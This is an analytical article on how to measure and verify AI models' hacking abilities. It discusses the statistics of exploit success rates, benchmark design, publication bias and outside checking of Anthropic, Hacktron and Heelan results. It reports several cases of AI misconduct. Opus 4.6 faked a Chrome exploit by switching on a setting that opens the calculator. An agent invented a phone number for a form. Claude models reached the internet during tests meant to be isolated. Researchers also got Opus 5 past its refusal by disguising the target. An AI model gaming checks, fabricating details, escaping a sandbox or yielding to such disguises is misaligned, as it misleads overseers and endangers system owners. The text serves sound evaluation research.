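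Some of the failures here were refusals. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42%, even though Anthropic had approved the accounts for security work. In 11 of the 66 runs with a refusal, the exploit still succeeded, because the agent had already saved it or carried on afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues kept every run in the total, including seven with infrastructure errors. Counting all seven as successes would raise the success rate per run only from 24.8% to 26.2%, so how they are counted hardly matters, unlike in Claude's case. The scaffold version may matter more. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 9 of 30 runs with one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and in 14 of 70 with another. The difference could be due to chance, but an effect of the version can't be ruled out with this design.

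### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Most tasks in these two studies take a few steps or a couple of hours. AISI built a much longer one, The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model must first find out what is on the network, then steal credentials, move between machines and copy data from a protected internal database.

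In the design McFadyen and colleagues describe, the model works in a standard scaffold that alternates between reasoning and action, with common security tools available. With a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the history can outgrow a model's context window, so the scaffold condenses it during the attempt. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which allow partial credit. In their study of budgets, they ran five attempts per model, half as many as AISI used for its published completion figures.

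In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that the newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could be luck. MindStudio's *AISI's Last Ones Benchmark*, a blog post by a software company, gives GPT-5.5 only 2 completions in 10, but AISI's own figure is safer to use.

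A count of completions leaves out partial progress. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps per attempt in April. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16, according to the technology news site The Decoder. On these averages alone, Mythos Preview seemed to get six steps further in a typical attempt.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps overstates how far its failed attempts got. Its ten attempts totalled about 220 steps, and the three that reached the end account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Roughly four-fifths of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three complete attempts.

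Completing a long chain of steps requires high reliability at each one. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. To complete 32 steps in 30% of attempts, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step, because 0.963³² is about 0.30. Completing them in 60% of attempts would require 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

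This model also predicts that, at a 30% completion rate, failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed attempts lasted about 18. The later steps may be harder than the early ones, or Mythos Preview may have recovered from early mistakes that the calculation assumes would end an attempt. Seven failed attempts are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Step counts are also a limited measure of danger. Happe and Cito warn that counting steps treats an attack as a single path, whereas real attacks branch and often offer several routes to the same machine. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps may have stolen nothing of value, or it may have left a human attacker with very little to do. A company with a similar network would learn more from which milestone stopped each attempt than from the average number of steps.

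### Which sources of variation each design controlled

| Tests | What the testers kept the same | What differed or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Erdem | Prompt, scaffold, server configuration, limit of 25 steps | Temperature, memory, saved scan results, outages, two copies of the server |
| Zhang and colleagues | Time limit, one submission per attempt, replay on a fresh copy, hidden checks | Scaffold and its version, refusals, a few infrastructure errors |
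| AISI's network range | Simulated network, order of steps, token limit | Checkpoint of Mythos Preview |
| Seah and colleagues (fraud and leakage strand) | Tasks, scaffold, replies from the tools | Language of the tasks, technical failures |

The first two studies are similar in size but measure different kinds of variation. With 100 runs on one server, Erdem could separate a model's typical mistakes from its rare ones and notice that failures clustered late in the night. Zhang and colleagues had only two runs in each configuration, too few to find such patterns within any one of them, but they could see that the same agent was dependable on one app and erratic on another. AISI's range has one target and ten attempts per model, so it doesn't measure variation between runs or between targets well. It does, however, test a complete attack, which would be very expensive to repeat 100 times.

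Erdem could have limited the damage from the outage without more runs. He tested the models one after another, so all of Claude's 100 runs fell within the same seven hours. If he had alternated between the models over the full 60 hours of the study, the overloaded servers would probably have spoiled far fewer of Claude's runs, and the successful ones would have shown sooner that Claude wasn't refusing.

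## Weighing one researcher's attempts against a systematic trial

Erdem, Zhang and colleagues, and AISI all set out to measure models, whereas security researchers usually set out to break into something. Their reports let readers work out a model's success rate only if the researchers happened to record enough information. Some publish the results of 100 identical runs, while others describe one success and mention "several" failures.

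### A hundred runs at one flaw

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, May 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up, and it was in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model had no tools and couldn't run code. It received about 3,300 lines of ksmbd's source code and a request to look for use-after-free flaws, and a script repeated the request 100 times. A run succeeded if o3 reported the known flaw, so the test measured finding a flaw, not exploiting one.

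o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan describes this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the evidence for any difference between those two models is weak. The exact intervals are 3.5% to 15% for o3 and 0.6% to 8.5% for Sonnet 3.7, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 93% chance that o3 is better, though perhaps not by much. Telling a rate of 8% from one of 3% would take about 325 runs per model. o3's lead over Sonnet 3.5 is more secure, with a p-value of 0.007.

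Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and made another 100 runs. o3 found the known flaw in only one of them, down from 8 before. The p-value for that drop is 0.03, so his data are better evidence that extra code makes o3 less likely to find the flaw than that o3 beats Sonnet 3.7.

While reading the output of those 100 runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about, in the code that logs a user off. The flaw was real and has since been fixed. A grader looking only for the known flaw would have marked this report as a false alarm. Heelan doesn't say how many of the runs reported the new flaw, so o3's success rate on it is unknown. He puts the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at about 1 to 50.

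A reader commented that the new flaw closely resembled the one Heelan was testing for, which is a reasonable limit on the claim. Heelan had told o3 which type of flaw to look for. In the first test, he also included the functions that each command calls, to a depth of three, because finding the known flaw required that much code. Someone searching for an unknown flaw wouldn't know how deep to go.

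His records have some gaps. For o3's first 100 runs, he lists 8 correct reports, 28 false reports and 66 runs that found no flaw, which add up to 102. Some runs may have produced two reports, but he doesn't explain the difference. He also deleted the file of code he had given the models and had to regenerate it. He believes the new file is effectively the same but hasn't rerun the test. He also hadn't tested whether his instructions helped. These gaps make the results harder to reproduce exactly, but they probably don't change the conclusions much, since a success rate of 6% or 10% would lead to the same ones.

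### More than 40 exploits for one flaw

Heelan's second experiment is closer to a systematic trial. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) describes how he gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his agents had discovered the flaw, so no model could have memorised an exploit for it. He set up six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 four.

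Heelan ran each agent ten times and limited each run to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. An automatic verifier checked the results. In one scenario, it waited for a network connection that QuickJS can't make in normal use, so a connection meant the exploit had worked. He also published his code, a technical write-up and the agents' raw data.

The headline figure of "more than 40 exploits" counts successes and is easy to misread without the number of runs. If Heelan ran each agent ten times in each scenario, there were 120 runs, and 40 successes would be a third of them. All the exploits also use the same flaw, so they provide little evidence about other flaws. Heelan cautions that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex than QuickJS. He also thinks his results provide weaker evidence about tasks such as moving through a monitored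 network, where one wrong step can end the attack.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file despite a long list of defences. The successful run took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, well above the usual limit, and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so he puts the true cost closer to $150. Raising the limit is reasonable when testing whether a model can do something at all, but a comparison with Opus 4.5 on that scenario would be fair only if both models had the same limit.

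### Twenty hours with an expert

The security company Hacktron has published a demonstration in which a person did much more. One of its researchers spent a week in 2026 getting Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit chain for Chrome 138, which was nine major versions out of date but still used by the chat app Discord. The chain used two flaws that Chrome's developers had already fixed in newer versions, and it opened the computer's calculator, a traditional way to show that an attacker's code can run.

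Few demonstrations record their failures as carefully as this one. Opus 4.6 went through 22 sessions and 27 failed approaches before it found one that worked. The researcher used 2.3 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and spent about 20 hours on what the report calls unsticking the model from dead ends.

According to the report, the researcher never operated the debugger or taught the model how to exploit anything, but did stop hopeless sessions and suggest more promising directions. After the model had wasted many sessions on flaws it chose itself, the researcher chose a workable one for it, and later chose the second flaw, which already had a public description in Chrome's bug tracker. Benchmarks such as ExploitGym also specify the flaw, but some of the flaws they include may not be exploitable, whereas an expert who has seen the model's early results can choose one that is.

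At one point, Opus 4.6 stopped working on the exploit, switched on a setting that lets a web page start other programs, and opened the calculator that way. A verifier that checked only whether the calculator opened would have counted this as a success. The researcher noticed, but someone with less experience might have published it as a working exploit.

Hacktron adds $4,000 for the researcher's time, for a total of $6,283, and calls that profitable because Google pays $10,000 for a working V8 exploit. But Google pays only for exploits of the latest version, and Discord paid the company just $5,000 for its previous submission. The total is also based on a single success, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the next one.

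The case shows that an expert and Opus 4.6 together could write an exploit chain for an outdated version of Chrome. The model's contribution is harder to judge. The report estimates that the work would normally take weeks of focused human effort, but nobody repeated it without the model.

### A failure one day and a success the next

The company's best-known case is a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how three researchers used a flaw in image-processing software to take control of OpenAI's help forum. A weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system then gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who used the forum, including OpenAI employees. They used one employee's account to submit a harmless change to OpenAI's private code as proof.

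The breach almost certainly happened. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that OpenAI fixed its side of the problem within about 14 hours and thanked the researchers. OpenAI also paid them $6,500, though it noted that its bounty programme excluded attacks on the forum itself.

The image-processing flaw was already known. KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), a German article that checked the report against public security notices, traced the flaw to a notice from 19 May 2026. The software's developers had fixed it, but the forum ran on a version of Linux that still included the old code. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw by looking for missing fixes.

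The difference between two models attracted the most attention. On 24 July, Opus 4.8 wrote an exploit that worked only with memory address randomisation, a defence, switched off. The team started several more sessions to make it work with that defence on, but all failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening. In a new session, Opus 5 wrote a working exploit for a Mac within three hours and then adapted it to the forum's software. By the next morning, the team had a working attack.

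CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes the attempts to exploit the flaw with Opus 4.8 as unsuccessful, while CNA writes that the researchers struggled to make it work consistently. Neither report mentions that Opus 4.8 had already written an exploit that worked without address randomisation.

The comparison suggests that Opus 5 is better at writing exploits. The team and the flaw were the same, and the researchers could not have become much more skilled in a single day. Newer models have also outperformed older ones in controlled tests, so most people would have expected an improvement.

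But other conditions changed along with the model. By the time Opus 5 arrived, the team had already spent a day on the problem, and Hacktron doesn't say whether the new session included the earlier exploit or notes on what had failed. Opus 5 also started with a Mac and moved to the forum's software afterwards, while the failed Opus 4.8 sessions had aimed at the forum's set-up directly. The team later left Opus 5 to work by itself for hours in a loop. Hacktron mentions no such loop for Opus 4.8 and gives no token limits for either model.

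The models' safeguards may have differed too. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the team used a special version of Claude for qualified security professionals. If only one of the two models came in that version, the comparison partly reflects a difference in safeguards. Even so, Opus 5 refused to write exploits for remote systems until the team disguised the target.

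Luck could also explain the result. Suppose "several" sessions means four, and the team had planned from the start to run four with Opus 4.8 and one with Opus 5. If the models were equally good and exactly one session succeeded, there would be a one in five chance that it was the Opus 5 session. A single success would have to follow 19 failures to be significant at even the one-sided 5% level.

A proper comparison would be fairly easy to run. The team could save the forum's software and its notes as they stood on the evening of 24 July, then give each model ten sessions from that point, in random order, with the same instructions and token limit. If Opus 5 succeeded in five sessions and Opus 4.8 in none, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.03. The trial would probably cost little, since the company spent less than $3,000 on tokens during the whole two-month project that grew out of this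 attack.

That project targeted the same image software at Slack, Meta and other companies. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* acknowledges that some of the attacks worked only after thousands of image uploads. Those uploads are closer to replays of an exploit than to new attempts by the model, so the model can succeed even if the attack takes a great deal of luck or patience to use. Hacktron also reports a clear jump in ability from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol during the project, but the objection to the earlier comparison applies here too, because the later model benefited from what the team had already learned about the software.

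Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, told CBS News that the attack would have taken him two to three months without Claude. He knows the work well, so his estimate deserves some weight, but it is one person's guess about something he didn't try, and his company sells security research done with AI.

| Case | Failures on record | Successes on record | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
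| Heelan, ksmbd | 92 of 100 runs for o3, 97 for Sonnet 3.7 and 100 for Sonnet 3.5; 99 for o3 with more code | 8, 3 and 0; 1 with more code | Choice of code and type of flaw, sorting of reports |
| Heelan, QuickJS | No count in the blog post, but raw data published | More than 40 exploits | Scenarios and verifier |
| Hacktron, Chrome | 27 approaches over 22 sessions | One exploit chain | About 20 hours of steering, choice of both flaws |
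| Hacktron, OpenAI forum | "Several" sessions with Opus 4.8 | One attack | A few hours of work, choice of target |

### Which successes people hear about

Even a careful report can mislead if the public hears only from people who succeeded. Suppose 200 researchers each make five attempts at the same task with a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Each researcher has a 4.9% chance of at least one success, because

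1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

About ten of the 200 researchers will therefore have a success to publish. If all ten accurately report one success in five attempts, readers will see ten independent reports of a 20% success rate, which is 20 times the true rate. The other 190 will publish nothing because their failures don't seem worth writing about.

If one in ten of the researchers who failed also published their results, readers would see about ten successes in 144 attempts, or 7%. That is still far too high, but much closer to the true rate.

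The number of published successes doesn't reveal how often a model succeeds. If each researcher makes five attempts and publishes once if any succeed, ten published successes could come from 200 researchers using a model that succeeds 1% of the time, or from 20 researchers using one that succeeds about 13% of the time. Readers can't tell which without knowing how many researchers tried, and usually nobody knows that.

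False successes get published in the same way. If the model can't do the task at all but the checks wrongly accept 1% of failures, about ten of the 200 researchers will still have a "success" to publish. Demonstrations therefore need stricter checks than ordinary trial runs, where a few errors in either direction make little difference.

Successes can also go unpublished. Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely disclose theirs, and companies may delay a report until they have fixed the flaw. The published record can therefore overstate how often models succeed while omitting some of the most serious things they have done.

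Heelan proposes that AI developers and government institutes run their agents against real, difficult targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, then publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits the agents produced. He says it doesn't matter if the agents produce no exploits, as long as the number of tokens is very large. The results would be even more useful if testers committed before the first run to publishing them, because the testers could not then decide whether to publish based on what they found.

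### Adding one success to a trial

Suppose a systematic trial finds 5 successes in 100 attempts, and someone then publishes one more success. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the average estimate after s successes in n attempts is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The trial alone gives an estimate of 6/102, or 5.9%. If the new success came from a single attempt under the same conditions, the total becomes 6 successes in 101 attempts. The demonstration, however dramatic, then raises the estimate by less than one percentage point, to 7/103, or 6.8%.

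If the researcher had failed 19 times before succeeding, the total would be 6 successes in 120 attempts and the estimate would fall to 5.7%. The same published success can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how many failures came before it. When that number is unknown, it is better to leave the demonstration out of the calculation than to count it as one success in one attempt.

A demonstration has far more effect on the claim that a model can't do a task at all. Five successes in 100 attempts had already refuted that claim. Suppose instead that all 100 attempts had failed. Someone who started with even odds that the task was impossible for the model, and otherwise thought every success rate equally likely, would now put the probability that it was impossible at 99%. One genuine success would reduce that probability to zero, but the estimated success rate would still be only about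 2%.

In practice, nobody can be certain that a success is genuine. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failures, a reported success on the next attempt lowers the probability of impossibility only from 99% to 98%, because the verifier is much more likely to have made a mistake than the attempt is to have succeeded. If it wrongly accepts one failure in 10,000, the probability falls to about 50%. Further independent checks can quickly remove the remaining doubt. For the OpenAI attack, these checks included a change submitted to private code and a fix by the company.

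The formula also applies only if the demonstration and the trial measured the same thing. The Chrome exploit took 20 hours of an expert's time, so it shouldn't count as the 899th attempt on ExploitGym, where the models work alone. It is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, which the benchmark didn't measure.

### When an expert and a benchmark disagree

Opus 4.6 did badly on ExploitGym, even though it was the model behind the Chrome exploit chain. According to the summary that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, every model except Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 solved fewer than 15 of the 898 tasks.

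The two results are compatible. In ExploitGym, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, while the Chrome work took a week and an expert helped the model whenever it got stuck. The number of tries may also account for some of the gap. Opus 4.6's success rate on ExploitGym was at most 1.6%, and the Chrome exploit came after 27 failed approaches. At a success rate of 1.5%, 28 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of at least one success. An approach in a long session isn't the same as a benchmark attempt, but the calculation shows that a model with a low score can still occasionally produce an impressive result.

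A company worried about skilled attackers should give more weight to the expert's success. Someone who wants to know whether an amateur could do the same should give more weight to the benchmark, since an amateur couldn't supply the 20 hours of expert work.

The opposite conflict arises when a model scores highly on a benchmark but an expert can't get it to hack a real target. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks can overstate a model's ability. If a task can be specified precisely enough for a benchmark, developers can also train models on it, and the test questions often leak into training data. Real tasks are also messier. In hacking, the real target may have defences that the benchmark switched off, or no exploitable flaw.

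A capable model can fail because an expert gave it poor instructions or an unsuitable scaffold, or because of bad luck. Many failed attempts by several skilled people would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Swapping the conditions could reveal the cause of either conflict. If the expert helps the model with a random sample of benchmark tasks and its score rises sharply, the help made the difference. If the model succeeds on the expert's target with only the benchmark's scaffold, the target was probably easier than the benchmark. If it fails, the expert's help, the larger budget or luck could still explain the earlier success, and repeated runs with a larger budget could separate these explanations.

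### A few long and realistic tests

Kapoor and colleagues don't think tests always need more runs. They argue for what they call open-world evaluations, in which an agent does a long, messy task in a real setting. The testers run it only once or a few times, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and study the logs closely instead of calculating a score. Kapoor and colleagues see these evaluations as a complement to benchmarks.

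Kapoor and colleagues' case against requiring large samples is partly practical. Anthropic's experiment in building a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) cost about $20,000, so repeating it 100 times would cost $2 million. Testers who insist on large samples will therefore test only short, cheap tasks. They also argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. To warn people about what models may soon do widely, testers need to know the best a model can do under favourable conditions. If an agent meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, a person can step in so that an irrelevant obstacle doesn't end the test.

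For their first test, the testers had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of these were to deal with Apple's rules, the testers' own approval step or a software crash, and the fifth was because the agent had lost track of its login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

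The logs contained details that a pass-or-fail grade would have left out. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. Later, without being told to save money, it changed how it checked for replies and cut its running cost from $35 to $3 an hour. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Heelan similarly found his new flaw in ksmbd by reading output that an automatic grader would have thrown away.

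Kapoor and colleagues accept many of the objections to such tests. Two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do, so a few runs can't rank models. The tests need expert reviewers, which limits who can run them, and even careful reviewers may miss things in very long logs. An agent with internet access may find a ready-made answer, and repeating the test a year later won't be a fair comparison because more information will be online. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent did by itself. Even treating the crash in the App Store test as a technical problem rather than the agent's failure was a judgement call.

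One weakness in their argument about best-case performance is that a single run may fall far short of the best a model can do. A test with only a few runs can therefore provide an early warning if the model succeeds, but a failure offers little reassurance unless the logs show what went wrong. Selective publication is also a danger. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k or the success rate per dollar where possible, but at $1,000 or more per run, few teams will be able to measure either well.

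A realistic hacking test may also damage somebody's system. Hacktron repeatedly crashed companies' image processors during its wider project, and few owners would agree to 100 attacks on a live service. The target can also change, as it did when OpenAI altered its sign-in system, after which nobody could repeat the last part of the attack.

Hacking tests have an advantage over the App Store test because a tester can often keep a private copy of vulnerable software but can't copy Apple's review department. A tester could still run the attack on the forum's software 100 times on an old copy, though not the attack on OpenAI's accounts. The tester could use one long, realistic test to find the step that gives the model the most trouble, then repeat that step many times on a private copy, starting from the state the model had reached in the real attack.

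## Checking by outsiders when the model or the flaw is secret

Other researchers could repeat Hacktron's attack on the forum's software, because Claude Opus 5 is on sale and the flaw is public. AI developers often make claims that are much harder to check, because they involve models nobody else can use and flaws nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic made several such claims in 2026, and outsiders could confirm much more about some than about others.

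### Two exploits in March and 181 in April

In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated 14 of them high severity. The Anthropic team then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported. To count as a success, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target system. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced exploits in only two cases. Both worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox and some of its other defences.

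In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the same experiment with Mythos Preview. The model wrote a working exploit 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of a processor register, which is a step towards running code. Carlini and colleagues don't give the total number of attempts, but there were at least 210, so the success rate was at most about 86%.

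Tom's Hardware gives the two results as 72.4% and 11.6%, which both imply 250 attempts. It wrongly describes the first as the share of vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview that the model could exploit. The 181 successes are attempts, not vulnerabilities, and Opus 4.6 had found the flaws. If the 250 attempts were independent, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 67% to 78%. But the attempts shared a limited set of flaws, and if a few easy ones account for most of the successes, Mythos Preview's success rate on a new Firefox flaw could be much lower.

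The improvement over Opus 4.6 is far too large to be luck, whatever the exact totals. But a footnote explains that the sandbox was still missing in April. Elsewhere, Carlini and colleagues write that all the exploits they discuss ran on fully hardened systems. That can apply only to the exploits for previously unknown flaws, which they discuss in the same section, not to the 181.

For some of the other April results, it is clearer how much was tried. In one test, Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and took full control of what the program ran next in ten cases, or about one in 700. In another, the team gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws, from which it chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The team also reported that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no exploit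 that worked over a network, which makes the successes easier to interpret.

The amount of human help varied. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody helped Mythos Preview attack FreeBSD, an operating system, after the first request. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance. That is outside evidence that the flaw is exploitable, but not that Mythos Preview worked alone. For web browsers, the model found the first steps by itself, and then the team worked with it to make the exploits more serious. A reader who sees only the claim that Mythos Preview chained four browser flaws could easily miss the team's help.

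### What 198 reviewed reports can support

Anthropic had found thousands of flaws by April, far more than it could check by hand. It paid security professionals to review reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. In 198 reports, the professionals gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and a rating within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues conclude that if this agreement holds for the remaining reports, Anthropic has found more than a thousand further critical flaws.

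The Wilson interval for exact agreement is 84% to 93%, so 198 reports are enough for a fairly precise estimate. But Anthropic sent its reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so agreement could be higher or lower among the remaining reports. The reviewers may also have agreed more readily if they saw the model's rating before giving their own. A severity rating is a judgement about a flaw, so the review provides no evidence about how often the model can write exploits.

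The rate of false reports also depends on what counts as a correct report. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports Anthropic sent to Mozilla were true positives. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of false reports below about 3%. But "true positive" seems to mean only that the bug was real, because Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge that not all the reports were relevant to security and count only 22 vulnerabilities.

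By October, the backlog had grown. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Reviewing the most severe reports first is the right way to protect users, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how many of the other 23,000 are real. Reviewing a random sample of 200 from those would give the share that are real to within about seven percentage points.

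### From showcases to counted trials

In June, Anthropic moved from demonstrations towards the precise benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues had wanted in May. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on flaws that a developer has fixed but many users haven't yet patched. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the flaw was.

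Six models each tried three times to turn the fix for each of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a proof of concept. Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 flaws and Opus 4.8 on 11. The team then ran the best three models 50 times on every flaw, or 900 runs per model. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept in all 50 runs for seven of the flaws. The exact interval for its success rate on each of those seven is 93% to 100%, which is too narrow to establish with three trials.

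For full exploits, the team went back to three trials. Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 exploited 2. Each trial began with a proof of concept from the earlier test. The reported times, including just under an hour for the first exploit, add the time of the fastest proof of concept to that of the fastest exploit. The target was the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser.

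In the Windows part of the study, Mythos Preview started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of the system through 8 of 21 flaws. The total cost was $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits in March had each cost about as much.

Anthropic ran all these trials itself, with safeguards turned off. The flaws, the patches and the design of the trials are public, so an outsider could rebuild most of the test. But the model is much harder to obtain, and an outsider who ran the trials with a commercially available model might get refusals instead of exploits.

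### Five attacks in October

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) returned to presenting demonstrations. It attributes five attack chains against widely used software to an unreleased research model. By then, outsiders could check parts of the account against public records, including CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in a public catalogue.

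| Target | What Anthropic reports | What public records confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Four flaws in sequence let a web page run code outside the browser's sandbox | Fixes in Chrome; Google credits an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" for some of them |
| Safari | A web page can read data from other sites where the user is signed in | Apple's fix for the central flaw, with credit to Anthropic's researchers and Claude |
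| Android | Someone with a locked, stolen phone can copy its photos | No public record found |
| Windows | An attacker can crash a server over the network | CVE-2026-33096, fixed in April; no finder named |
| Linux | An attacker can take over some servers without logging in | CVE-2026-98432, fixed in October |

The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) compared the claims with these records, but its reporter could not find one for the Android fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) points out a discrepancy in the Windows case. Anthropic places the flaw in the code for QUIC, a network protocol, while the CVE entry places it in HTTP.sys, the part of Windows that handles web requests. The newest version of the web's protocol runs over QUIC, so the two descriptions may refer to the same flaw, but the entry alone doesn't confirm this. The Windows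 attack also seems to use only one flaw and stops at a crash, so it is a chain only in a loose sense.

A vendor's fix and a CVE number are good evidence that a flaw existed. They don't show that flaws worked together in a chain, and they are even weaker evidence about the model. Google can confirm that it received a report and fixed a bug, but its staff didn't watch Claude find it. Anthropic says its Chrome findings received 62 CVE numbers from Google, including 13 for sandbox escapes. That is evidence of the number of flaws, but it doesn't show how many working chains they formed.

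The main limit on the October claims is the lack of information about what people did. Anthropic says the work needed initial prompting and little human involvement, but The Hacker News points out that the company doesn't break down what people did at each step. Clubic's *Claude a réussi à pirater Chrome, Safari et Android* reports that the researchers used a platform that launched many agents in parallel over several months. The public records don't show whether the five attacks came from 50 attempts or 50,000.

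A flaw can also exist without a CVE number. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox in April without assigning it a number or mentioning it in the release notes, which annoyed an outside researcher who had reported it.

### Five ways to check

The table below ranks five kinds of outside check, from weakest to strongest, by how much they can confirm about the model.

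| Check | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer confirmation | The flaw is real | Whether the exploit works, and who or what found the flaw |
| Replay of the exploit | The finished exploit works, and how reliably | Who wrote it, and after how many attempts |
| Transcript review | What the model and people did in the runs supplied | Whether the developer left out or repeated any runs |
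| Rerun by an institute | The success rate under conditions the institute controls | Whether the tasks and verifier are sound, if the institute keeps them private |
| Open replication | Whether anyone with the same model and materials gets similar results | How the model does on other targets |

This order is for claims about the model. A company deciding whether to update its servers needs only the maintainer's confirmation.

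Maintainers can also notice trends that one AI developer's claims would not establish. InfoQ (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, on a sudden change from useless AI reports to real ones. Another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct. That is at least a tenfold increase. Neither man works for Anthropic, but their comments cover reports from people using many tools.

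A replay tests the whole exploit against a real target. Hacking contests such as Pwn2Own do something similar by requiring contestants to show judges a working exploit. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a Firefox flaw that Mozilla fixed two days before the Berlin contest. According to OpenAI, nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit there, so the contest didn't test that finding.

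Transcripts are better evidence of what the model did. Anthropic ran its own models on *ExploitBench* and gave all the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The transcripts let them check how each exploit came about and look for human help or cheating. Each model also had a fixed total of 246 runs, so a missing run would have been noticeable. But a developer could repeat a run that went badly and hand over only the better transcript. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. Lee and Brumley could rule it out in future by starting the runs themselves and receiving the output directly.

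A reviewer needs more than a selection of transcripts. After Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were meant to be isolated, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The investigation concerns the models' behaviour, not their success rates, but similar access would let a reviewer look for attempts that a capability claim left out.

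An institute that runs the model itself can count the attempts. AISI did this with Mythos Preview on its simulated corporate network. Its result is the best outside evidence in this series that the model can carry out a long attack without help, but it can't confirm the 181 Firefox exploits because it comes from a different task.

Outsiders could check more of the work on Opus 4.6 because the model is on sale. Calysteon's *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research* compares one of Anthropic's March exploits with separate work on Apple software. In both cases, the model found similar ways around memory randomisation. This makes Anthropic's account of the exploit more plausible, but it doesn't replicate the March success rate, because the target and the amount of human help were different.

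### Publishing enough without helping attackers

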